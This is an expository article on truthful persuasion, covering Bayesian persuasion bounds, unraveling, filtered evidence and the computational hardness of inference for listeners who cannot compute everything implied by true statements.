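# Truthful persuasion of listeners who cannot compute what they are told

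## What limits truthful persuasion when the listener can compute everything?

Truthful persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes by telling them only true things. The *sender* knows more than the *listener* and chooses which truths to tell, in what order and in what form. The listener, whom economists call the receiver, forms a belief from what the sender says. A car dealer who obeys the advertising laws is roughly in the sender's position, and so is an AI system that never lies. Economists have studied truthful persuasion since about 1980, nearly always assuming an ideal listener who can work out everything that follows from what they hear. A truthful sender has fairly little power over such a listener. The sender can create some false beliefs, but there is a limit to how often, and under certain conditions the sender gains nothing by withholding bad news.

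### The averaging rule

The listener starts with a *prior*, the probability they give a claim before the sender speaks, and ends with a *posterior*, the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a claim C and a message m,

P(C | m) = P(m | C) · P(C) / P(m).

Suppose a dealer claims that a used car is reliable, and half of such cars are. A mechanic's inspection passes 90% of the reliable cars and 30% of the unreliable ones, and the dealer shows the listener the result. Out of 100 cars, 45 reliable and 15 unreliable ones pass, so a pass raises the listener's probability that the car is reliable from 0.5 to 45/60, or 0.75. The other 40 cars fail, and 5 of them are reliable, so a fail lowers the probability to 0.125.

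Weighting each posterior by the probability of its message gives 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, which is the prior again. This happens with any numbers, because P(m) · P(C | m) is the probability that C is true and the sender sends m, and adding that up over every possible message gives the probability that C is true. So a Bayesian listener's posteriors, weighted by how likely each message is, average to the prior. This is the *averaging rule*, also called Bayes plausibility or conservation of expected evidence. A listener who expects a conversation to make them more confident should therefore be more confident already.

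### A ceiling on how often a false claim can win

Suppose the sender wants the listener to give the claim a probability of at least q, where q is higher than the prior p. Collect all the messages that would do it and call the collection A. By the averaging rule, p equals the sum of P(m) · P(C | m) over all messages. Dropping the messages outside A can only make the sum smaller, and every posterior that remains is at least q. Hence p ≥ q · P(A), or

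P(A) ≤ p/q.

That covers true and false claims together. For the false ones, take any message in A. The listener gives C at least q after hearing it, and gives "not C" at most 1−q, so P(m and not C) is at most (1−q)/q times P(m and C). Add up over A, and use the fact that P(A and C) cannot be more than p. The result is that P(A and not C) ≤ p(1−q)/q. Dividing by 1−p, the probability that the claim is false, gives

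P(A | not C) ≤ p(1−q) / (q(1−p)).

This is the *persuasion bound*. In terms of odds, the sender's chance of success with a false claim is at most the prior odds divided by the target odds. With a prior of 0.1 and a target of 0.9, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the target odds are 9 to 1, so a false claim succeeds at most 1/81 of the time, or about 1.2%. Counting true claims as well, the listener reaches 0.9 at most 11% of the time.

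| Prior p | Target q | Ceiling over all cases | Ceiling when the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 60% | 42.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 10.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.11% |

The proof does not assume that the sender is honest. The same upper limit applies to a liar if the listener knows how often the liar sends each message when the claim is true and how often when it is false, because a message's strength as evidence depends only on those two frequencies.

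Talking for longer does not help the sender either. Even if a conversation can run for a year and the sender can stop as soon as the listener's confidence reaches q, the whole transcript up to that moment can be treated as a single message. The listener's posterior after that message is at least q, and no two such transcripts can occur in the same conversation, so the same sum gives the same ceiling.

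The bound leaves two things open. Its probabilities are the listener's own, so they match real frequencies only if the prior matches how often claims of this kind are true and the listener is right about the sender's habits. The ceiling is also an average over all the ways the claim might be false. A rare kind of unreliable car might pass the inspection every time, so that its buyers are always wrong, without breaching the bound.

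### The prosecutor who reaches the ceiling

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses an example, now standard in the field, to show whether a sender can get that far. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She wants to be right, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, what to ask the expert witness), and he must by law report its full outcome.

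If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation settles every case, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. His best choice is a partially informative investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get a "guilty" result. When the judge sees that result, her posterior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

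The prosecutor reaches both ceilings exactly, as the second row of the table shows, and his method explains why he can't go further. The judge acquits only when she is certain of innocence, so no guilty defendant is acquitted. When she convicts, she is exactly indifferent between the two verdicts, so he has made her no surer of guilt than she needs to be.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that the averaging rule is the only restriction that Bayes' rule puts on the sender. Every spread of posteriors that averages to the prior results from some investigation. The sender's best result can therefore be read off a graph. The prosecutor's payoff, plotted against the judge's belief, is zero below 0.5 and one from 0.5 upwards. The best average payoff for each prior is the height of the lowest curve that lies on or above this plot and whose slope never increases. Here that curve rises in a straight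 line from zero at belief 0 to one at belief 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, the share of defendants convicted.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 of 100 cases. With the investigation, she is right about all 40 acquittals and half of the 60 convictions, which is also 70. More generally, a listener who knows how the sender chooses and reasons correctly can always act as if the message had never arrived, so listening cannot hurt them on average, though this guarantee is easily lost.

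### Why silence gives the sender away

The prosecutor commits himself to an investigation before he knows what it will find, and he cannot hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this a key assumption. Many senders, however, already have the facts when they decide what to mention. Economists use a second argument, called *unraveling*, to show what protects the listener from these senders.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with boxes of apples. A seller knows how many apples are in a box. Buyers know that it holds between zero and 100 and that the seller knows the number. The seller may state the exact number, say "at least three", or say nothing, but may not lie. What should a buyer infer when the seller says nothing?

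A seller with 100 apples will say so, because no other statement brings a higher price. Buyers can therefore infer that a silent seller has fewer than 100. A seller with 99 then has the best box among the silent sellers, and buyers who pay for the average of those boxes will underpay for it, so that seller speaks up too. The same reasoning applies to 98, then 97, and so on, until buyers take silence to mean an empty box. It also applies to vague statements. "At least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller said, and the seller, knowing this, does best to tell the whole truth.

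Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product and can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport any. The proof uses the averaging rule. Whatever the data are, the salesman could reveal them in full. He picks the report that sells the most, so the buyer's estimate of quality after his report can never be lower than the estimate she would form from the full data. But both estimates, averaged over everything the data might have been, equal the buyer's original estimate. Since the first is never lower than the second and their averages are equal, the buyer's estimate must always match the one she would have formed under full disclosure. Milgrom describes her attitude as "extreme skepticism".

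Unraveling needs more favourable conditions than the persuasion bound does. The buyer must know which way the seller's interests run, and statements must be easy to make and verify. The buyer must also know that the seller has the information. Milgrom acknowledges that this is a demanding condition, because it in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If a salesman might honestly have no test results, his silence is much harder to interpret.

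Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only limited information, in one of the earliest results on limited listeners. Suppose there are ten test scores and the buyer can absorb only three. In equilibrium the salesman shows the best three, say 92, 90 and 87, and the buyer concludes that each of the other seven is 87 or lower. The salesman no longer discloses everything, so the buyer knows less than she could. But her beliefs are still right on average, because she can work out what his selection implies about the rest.

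### What the listener has to be able to do

Both arguments assume abilities that no real listener fully has. One is knowledge of how the sender chooses messages. Little's (2023) survey of formal models of persuasion considers only targets who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule, which is the usual practice. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay from the online rationality collection Read the Sequences, has an example that shows how much depends on this knowledge. A coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, with equal prior probability. Someone flips it ten times and then truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. What is the probability that the coin favours heads?

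Even a listener who can compute everything needs to know how the speaker chose which facts to report. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. The coin is flipped ten times, and the speaker truthfully names three flips that landed heads. If the speaker chose those three positions in advance, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the probability that it does is 8/9, or 89%. If the speaker's rule was to name every head, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 1 to 16 and the probability is about 6%. Economists and philosophers call truths selected by the speaker *filtered evidence*.

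The persuasion bound can fail when a listener gets the selection rule wrong. For example, a speaker might report only the heads from ten coin flips, while the listener treats each reported head as if the speaker had chosen that position beforehand. A coin that favours tails still gives three or more heads about 70% of the time, and whenever it does, this listener becomes at least 89% confident of something false. For a listener who understood the rule, that would happen at most 12.5% of the time.

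The arguments also need *logical omniscience*, the useful but false assumption that someone already knows everything that follows from what they believe. They use it first when the listener works out which states of the world are compatible with the message, and again in unraveling, when the buyer follows a hundred-step chain of reasoning about apples. The statistician Leonard Savage was uneasy about the assumption, and the philosopher Hacking took up his problem. Hacking starts with a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. Probability theory requires that person to compute the digit before betting, even if the computation costs more than the prize. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses as an epigraph Alan Turing's earlier, related complaint that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that when a mind meets a fact, "all consequences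 of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it".

Finally, the listener has to end up with the correct posterior as a number. The averaging rule is a fact about the true conditional probability P(C | m). It does not apply to whatever figure a tired or hurried listener arrives at instead. If the listener's errors lean in a predictable direction, nothing in the proof stops a sender from choosing the messages on which they lean the right way. (A weaker property, calibration, under which claims held with probability q turn out true in a fraction q of cases, can stand in for part of the Bayesian calculation.)

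Grossman's model covers only facts that take negligible effort to communicate, like the weight of a diamond. He recognized that some facts are harder to convey, but set them aside. A doctor could in principle explain to a patient exactly what he has contributed to the study of ulcers, but the explanation might take four years of medical school. This leaves open what happens when the sender's facts are true and the listener knows exactly how the sender chooses them, but cannot draw all the consequences or compute the posterior.

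### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Saying that a listener "cannot" compute something requires a theory of which computations are feasible. Complexity theory measures how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Aaronson compares the gap to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The line is a bit arbitrary, since a method that needed n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient but be useless. The field has kept it because it separates feasible from infeasible methods well enough in practice. A *computationally bounded* listener can carry out only polynomial-time calculations.

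*P* is the class of problems that some polynomial-time method solves. *NP* is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, however hard they are to find. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of an employee who must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. *coNP* is the class of yes-or-no questions where a "no" has a proof that is quick to check. An example is whether a conclusion follows from a set of simple true-or-false statements. A single case in which the statements hold and the conclusion fails proves a "no", but nobody knows a kind of short proof that exists for every "yes".

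A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for everything in NP. Tens of thousands of problems in NP are themselves NP-hard, so either all of them have fast methods or none do. Which is true is the open question of P versus NP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, meaning that none do. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue. The field has regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Aaronson now thinks a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off, while Fortnow expects not to see one in his lifetime. Nearly all hardness results about listeners therefore assume P ≠ NP or some stronger conjecture.

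*Counting problems* require finding how many solutions there are, not just whether one exists. Their class is called *#P* (pronounced "sharp P"), and they are at least as hard as the corresponding problems in NP, since anyone who can count the solutions can see whether the count is zero. Applying Bayes' rule is a counting problem. If every combination of facts is equally likely to begin with, the posterior for a claim is the number of combinations that fit the message and make the claim true, divided by the number that fit the message. With 100 yes-or-no facts there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a machine that checked a trillion of them every second would need 40 billion years. There is often a shortcut, but the hard cases have none. Senders can face hard counting problems too. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, Dughmi and Xu (2016) studied a sender who recommends one of several actions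 to a listener who updates perfectly. They proved that when the actions' payoffs are independent but differently distributed, it is #P-hard to compute how well the sender's best strategy would do.

NP-hardness and #P-hardness are worst-case notions. If the conjectures hold, no fast method handles every instance, but fast methods may still handle nearly all the instances anyone meets. *Computational Complexity* likewise notes that P ≠ NP could be true even if software works fine on the problems people care about. Average-case hardness is stronger. It means that a practical method can generate random instances, and no fast method can solve more than a small share of them. The difference matters a great deal when one party sets the problems for the other. Worst-case hardness guarantees that some baffling message exists, but the sender might have no way to find it. Average-case hardness lets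 the sender produce baffling messages on demand, and cryptographers rely on this.

The last term comes from cryptography. Two sources of messages are *computationally indistinguishable* if every polynomial-time test gives nearly the same results on both, with a difference that shrinks faster than one over any power of n. The usual example involves a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. Aaronson notes that nobody has proved such generators exist, though there are many plausible candidates and modern cryptography depends on some of them working. Suppose a sender tosses a fair coin and then publishes a million bits. If the coin lands heads, the bits come from a generator with a 100-bit seed, and if it lands tails, they are truly random. A listener with unlimited computing power can run the generator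 on all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, check whether any of them produces the published string, and know almost for certain how the coin landed. A bounded listener who sees the same string and knows the sender's procedure can do hardly better than guess.

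## How hard is it to work out what true statements imply, and what was left out?

A listener who hears only true statements must still deduce what follows from them, compute how probable the claim now is, and infer something from what the sender chose not to mention. An ideal listener does all of this instantly. For a computationally bounded listener, these tasks differ in difficulty, and statements that make deduction trivial can still leave the probability too hard to compute.

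### A true sentence that tells the listener nothing

Suppose the law obliges a manufacturer to disclose whether a product passed its safety test. The manufacturer publishes a 617-digit number N and one sentence: "The product passed exactly if the smaller prime factor of N ends in 3 or 7." The manufacturer made this sentence true by choosing two suitable primes of about 300 digits each and multiplying them to get N. If the product passed, the smaller prime ends in 3 or 7 and the larger in 1 or 9. If it failed, the endings are swapped. N ends in 3 or 7 in both cases, so its last digit doesn't reveal the result. With small numbers, anyone can work out the result. If N is 77, which is 7 × 11, the product passed, and if N is 187, which is 11 × 17, it failed.

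An ideal listener factors N at once and becomes certain, one way or the other. A bounded listener stays at the prior, because N has 617 digits (2048 bits), too many to factor at present. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher set the public record of 896 bits in September 2026, with the help of the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors. Ivezic puts 2048 bits out of reach of any classical computer. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents have since made attacks on 1024-bit numbers cheaper, but that 2048 bits remain secure. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) extrapolates from the usual formula for the best known factoring method that 2048 bits would take about 35 billion times as much work as the record did.

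The example assumes that factoring is hard and that the last digit of the smaller factor can't be guessed without finding the factors. No method for guessing it is publicly known. The first assumption is less safe than it was. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use but won't say which ones. If factoring turns out to be affected, the manufacturer could build the same kind of message on one of the newer post-quantum standards, which the two companies say are unaffected.

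The message doesn't deceive the bounded listener. If half of all products pass, a listener who hears many such sentences and stays at 0.5 is right on average, and the persuasion bound holds. But the message does prevent unraveling. Grossman's buyers punish a seller for silence, whereas this manufacturer has stated the test result in a form that fully determines the answer, and it can truthfully say that it has disclosed everything.

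The listener can still be suspicious of the wording. A manufacturer with a good result would have written "it passed", so a listener who knows that plain words were available can treat the factoring sentence as if the manufacturer had said nothing, and assume the worst. This works because the sentence is obviously contrived. A 300-page technical annex might be equally unreadable, but the listener can't easily tell whether the sender made it hard to read on purpose or the subject is hard to explain.

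### Computing the probability

Even when nothing is hidden in a code and every consequence is easy to find, the listener may be unable to work out how likely a claim is. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of three suppliers, A, B and C, a firm paid, and at first considers all eight combinations equally likely. The firm truthfully says that it did not pay both A and B, and did not pay both B and C. Five combinations remain: nobody, A alone, B alone, C alone, or A and C. The probability that the firm paid B falls from 1/2 to 1/5, and the probability that it paid A falls from 1/2 to 2/5.

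Now suppose there are 300 suppliers and a thousand such statements linking them. Deduction is still easy. The statements are always consistent, since the firm might have paid nobody, and it's quick to check whether they rule out any particular pair. But finding the probability that the firm paid A requires counting all the combinations of payments that the statements allow. Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that such counting is intractable even for Horn formulas, a simple family of rules that includes these statements and for which deduction takes time proportional to the length of the text. For most of the restricted families he studied, even approximating the count is intractable.

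Most research on the difficulty of updating uses *Bayesian networks*. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable has arrows from the variables that directly influence it (its parents) and a table giving its probability for each combination of their values. The probability of a complete state of the world is the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

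A hundred yes-or-no variables, each with at most three parents, need no more than 800 table entries, whereas listing every state would take about 10³⁰. So the listener can easily store a complete and correct model of the world, but will have difficulty using it.

Cooper proved in 1990 that computing an exact posterior in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a network can encode any logical puzzle of the kind that defines NP. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the posterior is NP-hard too. In the form given in the textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, their result is that estimating a posterior to within any fixed error smaller than 0.5 is NP-hard. A listener who always answers "0.5" is never off by more than 0.5, so guaranteeing any smaller fixed error is intractable in the worst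 case.

A short construction shows why. Take a puzzle that asks whether any outcome of n coin tosses satisfies a long list of conditions. Add ten more tosses and a claim C, which has a prior of 0.5 and is independent of the tosses. The sender truthfully says: "Either C is true and the first n tosses satisfy all the conditions, or C is false and every toss came up heads." If k outcomes of the first n tosses satisfy the conditions, then C is true in 1024k of the surviving combinations and false in just one, so

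P(C | message) = 1024k / (1024k + 1).

The posterior is zero if the puzzle has no solution and at least 1024/1025, or about 99.9%, if it has one or more. So a listener who could tell only whether the posterior was above or below 0.5 would know whether the puzzle has a solution.

Dagum and Luby also ruled out efficient randomized estimates, under a standard conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Roth showed that even approximating a posterior to within a constant factor is #P-hard. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* shows that several common relaxations of the counting problem, meant to make it manageable, remain hard. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) studies networks whose tables may conflict, and proves that even deciding whether any probability distribution satisfies all the tables is NP-hard.

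Several restricted cases are easy:

- When at most one path joins any two variables and no variable has many parents, message-passing methods compute posteriors in polynomial time.
- When the network has small *treewidth*, a measure of how far it is from being a simple tree, the time grows only linearly with the number of variables, though exponentially with the treewidth.
- When no probability in the tables is extreme, a sampling method that Dagum and Luby published in 1997 gives good estimates.

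The second case has a converse. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved that no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time, assuming that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. A method might still handle some of these networks efficiently by exploiting other special structure.

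Huggins concludes from the third case that determinism is the source of the difficulty, because probabilities near 0 and 1 let a network encode logical rules, and therefore puzzles. But many weak observations can add up to a strong one. A hundred independent test results that each favour a hypothesis by 3 to 2 together favour it by about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Moderate probabilities in the network's tables therefore help a listener who has observed a few facts much more than one to whom the sender has given a great many.

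These easy cases protect the listener less than they seem to, because the sender partly determines whether the listener's problem is easy. Two variables may be unrelated in the world, but once the sender says "at least one of these happened", the listener has to consider them together. Using only true statements, a sender can help the listener by keeping the problem in separate pieces, or deliberately make it harder by linking them.

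### Inferring from what the sender left out

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5 and there are ten independent clues about it. Each clue is favourable with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The sender knows all ten and shows the listener three, all favourable. How confident should the listener be?

Taken at face value, each favourable clue multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so three of them give odds of 3.375 to 1 and a probability of 0.77. But if the sender has room for only three clues and always shows favourable ones, the listener learns only that at least three of the ten were favourable. That happens 98.8% of the time when the claim is true and 83.3% of the time when it is false, so the odds are only 1.19 to 1 and the probability is 0.54.

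As with the coin flips, a listener who takes the clues at face value exceeds the persuasion bound. Their posterior reaches 0.77 for 83% of false claims, when the bound allows at most 30%. If the sender had room for all ten clues and would have shown every favourable one, the seven left out must be unfavourable, and taking them into account lowers the posterior to 0.16.

A sender who must disclose all ten clues can use the factoring trick, stating three favourable ones in plain words and giving the other seven as facts about large numbers. A listener who knows that the sender states every favourable clue plainly should again arrive at 0.16, while one who ignores the clues they can't work out will again arrive at 0.77.

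These sums are easy because the clues are independent and interchangeable. Only the number of favourable clues matters, so the listener has eleven cases to consider. When facts interact, a fact's meaning depends on its company. Either of two medicines might improve a patient's chances, for instance, while the two together are dangerous. The listener then needs the general formula. Write σ(ω) for the set of facts that the sender would show in state ω. When the sender shows the set S,

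P(C | S shown) = (total probability of states where C is true and σ(ω) = S) / (total probability of states where σ(ω) = S).

To find σ(ω), the listener has to work out which true facts the sender would have selected in each possible state. With N true facts, there are 2ᴺ possible selections. Ten facts give 1,024 selections in each state, which a computer can check quickly, but 50 facts give about 10¹⁵. The sender's choice also depends on how the sender expects the listener to read it, so the listener can't always work through the states one at a time.

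### How hard is it to find the persuasive facts?

The sender also has a search problem, which Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, poses as a yes-or-no question. Given a set of possible states with their probabilities, a claim, a collection of facts (each true in some states and false in others) and a threshold p, can some selection of these facts raise the listener's probability for the claim to at least p? Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete.

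Membership in NP is the simpler half of the proof, because anyone given a proposed selection can remove the states it rules out, add up the probabilities of the rest and compare the total with p. Wojtowicz uses this asymmetry between finding and checking to explain why people fall for persuasion even when all the relevant information is public. A persuasive account is hard to discover but easy to adopt when somebody else supplies it. The asymmetry might also explain why law, lobbying and public relations have needed so much skilled labour.

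To show that the problem is hard, Wojtowicz starts from *exact cover*, the problem of deciding whether you can choose subsets from a given list that together contain every element of a set exactly once. The construction makes two copies of each element, treats each copy as a possible state, and adds one favourable state, z. Each subset has a corresponding fact, which is true in z, in the first copies of elements inside the subset, and in the second copies of elements outside it. The threshold is certainty, so a selection of facts succeeds if it rules out every state except z. Choosing a subset rules out the second copies of its elements, so the chosen subsets must cover the whole set to rule out every second copy. The first copies are meant to prevent overlaps.

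This construction doesn't quite work. Removing the first copies guarantees only that no element lies in *all* the chosen subsets, while an exact cover requires that no element lies in *two* of them. For example, the subsets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} together pass the test but contain no exact cover of {1,2,3}. No construction of this kind could work with a threshold of certainty. Each additional fact can only eliminate more states, and no fact eliminates z, so the sender can show every fact and check whether the listener becomes certain.

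The theorem is still true, and setting the threshold below certainty repairs the proof. In the repaired version, each fact hurts the sender's case as well as helping it. Suppose a defence lawyer wants a judge to believe that the defendant is innocent. There are 15 equally likely scenarios, eight innocent and seven guilty. The lawyer has three facts, and each rules out three guilty scenarios and a different innocent one. Fact 1 rules out guilty scenarios 1, 2 and 3, fact 2 rules out 4, 5 and 6, and fact 3 rules out 3, 4 and 5. No fact rules out guilty scenario 7.

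| Facts shown | Innocent scenarios left | Guilty scenarios left | Probability of innocence at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 | 53% |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| All three | 5 | 1 | 83% |

Facts 1 and 2 do best because they rule out guilty scenarios 1 to 6 without overlapping. If scenario 7 happened, all three facts are true, so the lawyer has told no lies, but the guilty client looks 86% likely to be innocent.

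The general version, which is also NP-complete, uses n triples drawn from 3q elements and asks whether q of the triples cover every element exactly once. Each element gets a guilty scenario. There is also one guilty scenario that no fact removes, and there are G = n + 2q + 1 innocent scenarios. Each triple becomes a fact that removes one innocent scenario and the guilty scenarios for its three elements. The threshold is (G−q)/(G−q+1), or odds of G−q to 1. A selection that leaves two or more guilty scenarios has odds of at most G/2, which is too low because G is larger than 2q. The selection must therefore cover every element, which takes at least q triples, and more than q would remove too many innocent scenarios. Only q triples that don't overlap reach the threshold.

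### What the theorem assumes

Wojtowicz's model lists every state explicitly. This strengthens the hardness result, since the search is hard even when the list is short enough to write down. But the claim that checking is easy depends on the list. If a Bayesian network describes the states instead, checking a supplied selection means computing a posterior, which is intractable in general. People do adopt other people's arguments in very large worlds, but they can't be doing it by checking them in Wojtowicz's sense.

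The model also assumes that the listener takes the facts at face value. In the courtroom example, suppose the lawyer shows facts 2 and 3. At face value, nine scenarios remain, and the defendant is innocent in six of them, so innocence looks 67% likely. But fact 1 is also true in six of the nine, and in those six the lawyer would have shown facts 1 and 2 instead. Only the other three scenarios would have led the lawyer to show facts 2 and 3, and the defendant is guilty in two of them, so the correct probability of innocence is 33%.

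A judge who reasons this way has to solve the lawyer's problem in every scenario. With three facts, that takes a few minutes. With hundreds, the direct method requires the judge to solve an NP-hard problem for each scenario, while the lawyer solves it only once. The judge also has to anticipate that a lawyer who expects a sceptical judge may choose differently.

Finally, the theorem concerns only the worst case and an exact threshold. Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. If the facts are independent measurements and the claim is that their average is high, the sender just shows the highest ones. And with 1,000 triples and 300 elements, a selection that covers every element but uses one triple too many falls short of the threshold by less than one part in a million, which is too little to matter to a real sender. The theorem therefore doesn't show that it is hard to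 be *almost* as persuasive as possible.

### Which hardness results protect the listener?

Listeners could benefit when manipulation is computationally hard for the sender, because a manipulation that nobody can find does no harm. Results on this in economics and computer science vary by model, and mostly depend on what the sender can commit to and what it can show.

Dughmi and Xu's hardness result concerns actions whose payoffs follow different distributions. They also found that when the payoffs are independent and all follow the same distribution, the sender can efficiently compute the best policy for recommending actions. In one of their examples, an adviser cares about long-term returns and an investor cares about short-term ones. The adviser gets an expected long-term return of 1/3 by either fully disclosing two stocks' prospects or saying nothing, but 5/9 by using the best recommendation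 policy.

Even in the general case, a sender who can draw random samples of possible payoffs can get close to the optimum by solving one modest optimization problem on the sample, though the recommended action may be slightly worse for the listener than some other action. This hardness result applies only to finding the exact optimum, so it gives the listener almost no protection from a sender who comes close to it.

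In *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020), the sender must show real evidence, such as grades or test scores, that exists in some states and not in others, and the listener either accepts or rejects. If the sender commits to a policy, then unless P = NP, no efficient method always comes within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best result, where n is the number of states and ε is any small positive number. With a thousand states, a sender limited to efficient methods might get only a tiny fraction of what an unlimited one would.

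That protection disappears if the sender can always stay silent, as is the case in most real conversations. The sender can then usually copy the prosecutor from Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. It stays silent in every favourable state and in just enough unfavourable ones to leave the listener indifferent between accepting and rejecting. In the remaining states it shows some piece of evidence, provided one is available. The listener then accepts as often as the averaging rule allows.

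Hoefer and colleagues also consider a listener who announces in advance which evidence will be enough, as an employer does when setting a pass mark. Always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is right more often, achieves at least half of the best possible accuracy. Unless P = NP, no efficient method guarantees a noticeably better fraction in general, even when the sender can always stay silent. So under fairly ordinary conditions, setting a good standard of proof is computationally hard for the listener, while the sender's problem is easy.

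Both problems become easy again if the sender can prove any true statement of the form "the state is one of these", as in Grossman's and Milgrom's models. So when the states are few enough to list, classical unraveling is fragile for reasons other than computation. Computation becomes a difficulty with more states than can be listed and with evidence that proves only some of these statements.

Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (2018) proved in *Persuasion with Limited Communication* that when the number of different messages is capped, it is NP-hard for the sender to get within any constant factor of its best result. A form with five tick-boxes might therefore leave less room for manipulation than a free-text report. But a cap also restricts honest, well-meaning senders, and in some of the paper's examples it sharply reduces what they can achieve.

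Truthful persuasion can be usefully compared with *cheap talk*, in which the sender makes no commitment and may say anything, true or false. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is NP-hard to approximate, beyond a certain accuracy, how well the sender can do in equilibrium. It is also NP-hard to decide whether the listener can gain anything from the conversation, which makes it hard for the listener to know whether to pay attention. The sender's problem becomes easy when there are only two possible actions or a fixed number of states.

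Any real protection depends on how much computing the sender can do. Suppose the sender could find the best selection of facts only by trying every possible selection. A person who assessed one selection a minute would need about 17 hours for ten facts. A machine that tried a trillion a second would finish 40 facts in about a second and 60 in about two weeks. A machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more facts in the same two weeks, so raw speed helps surprisingly little with a truly exponential problem. Better methods help much more, and a sender who will settle for a nearly optimal selection may not need to try every one.

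The listener's position depends on how much more the sender can compute than the listener. When neither can search the possibilities, the sender has to rely on a rule of thumb, such as showing the five most striking facts, and a listener who knows the rule can correct for it with little computation. When only the sender can search, the correct posterior still exists and still obeys the persuasion bound, but it depends on choices that the listener can't reproduce with a simple rule. A sender who gains computing power therefore harms the listener in two ways, by making better selections and by making them harder to discount.

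The factoring message is even worse for the listener because the sender needs hardly any computing power to create it. Multiplying two large primes takes a fraction of a second, but factoring the product is infeasible. A seller of financial products can likewise plant a pattern that is easy to create but infeasible to find. A sender who chooses which true theorems to announce can also exploit a listener who does not yet know what follows from them.

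## Can a stream of true theorems push a listener's belief anywhere?

A listener who hasn't worked out a mathematical fact has to treat it as uncertain. The definition of π settles whether its trillionth digit is even, but someone who hasn't done the calculation can sensibly give "even" a probability of about a half. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this *logical uncertainty*. The listener can reduce it by thinking for longer, but not by observing the world.

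Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty, as the statistician I. J. Good had recognised by 1950. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Suppose the trillionth digit is in fact even. Every statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is even, and the listener must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2.

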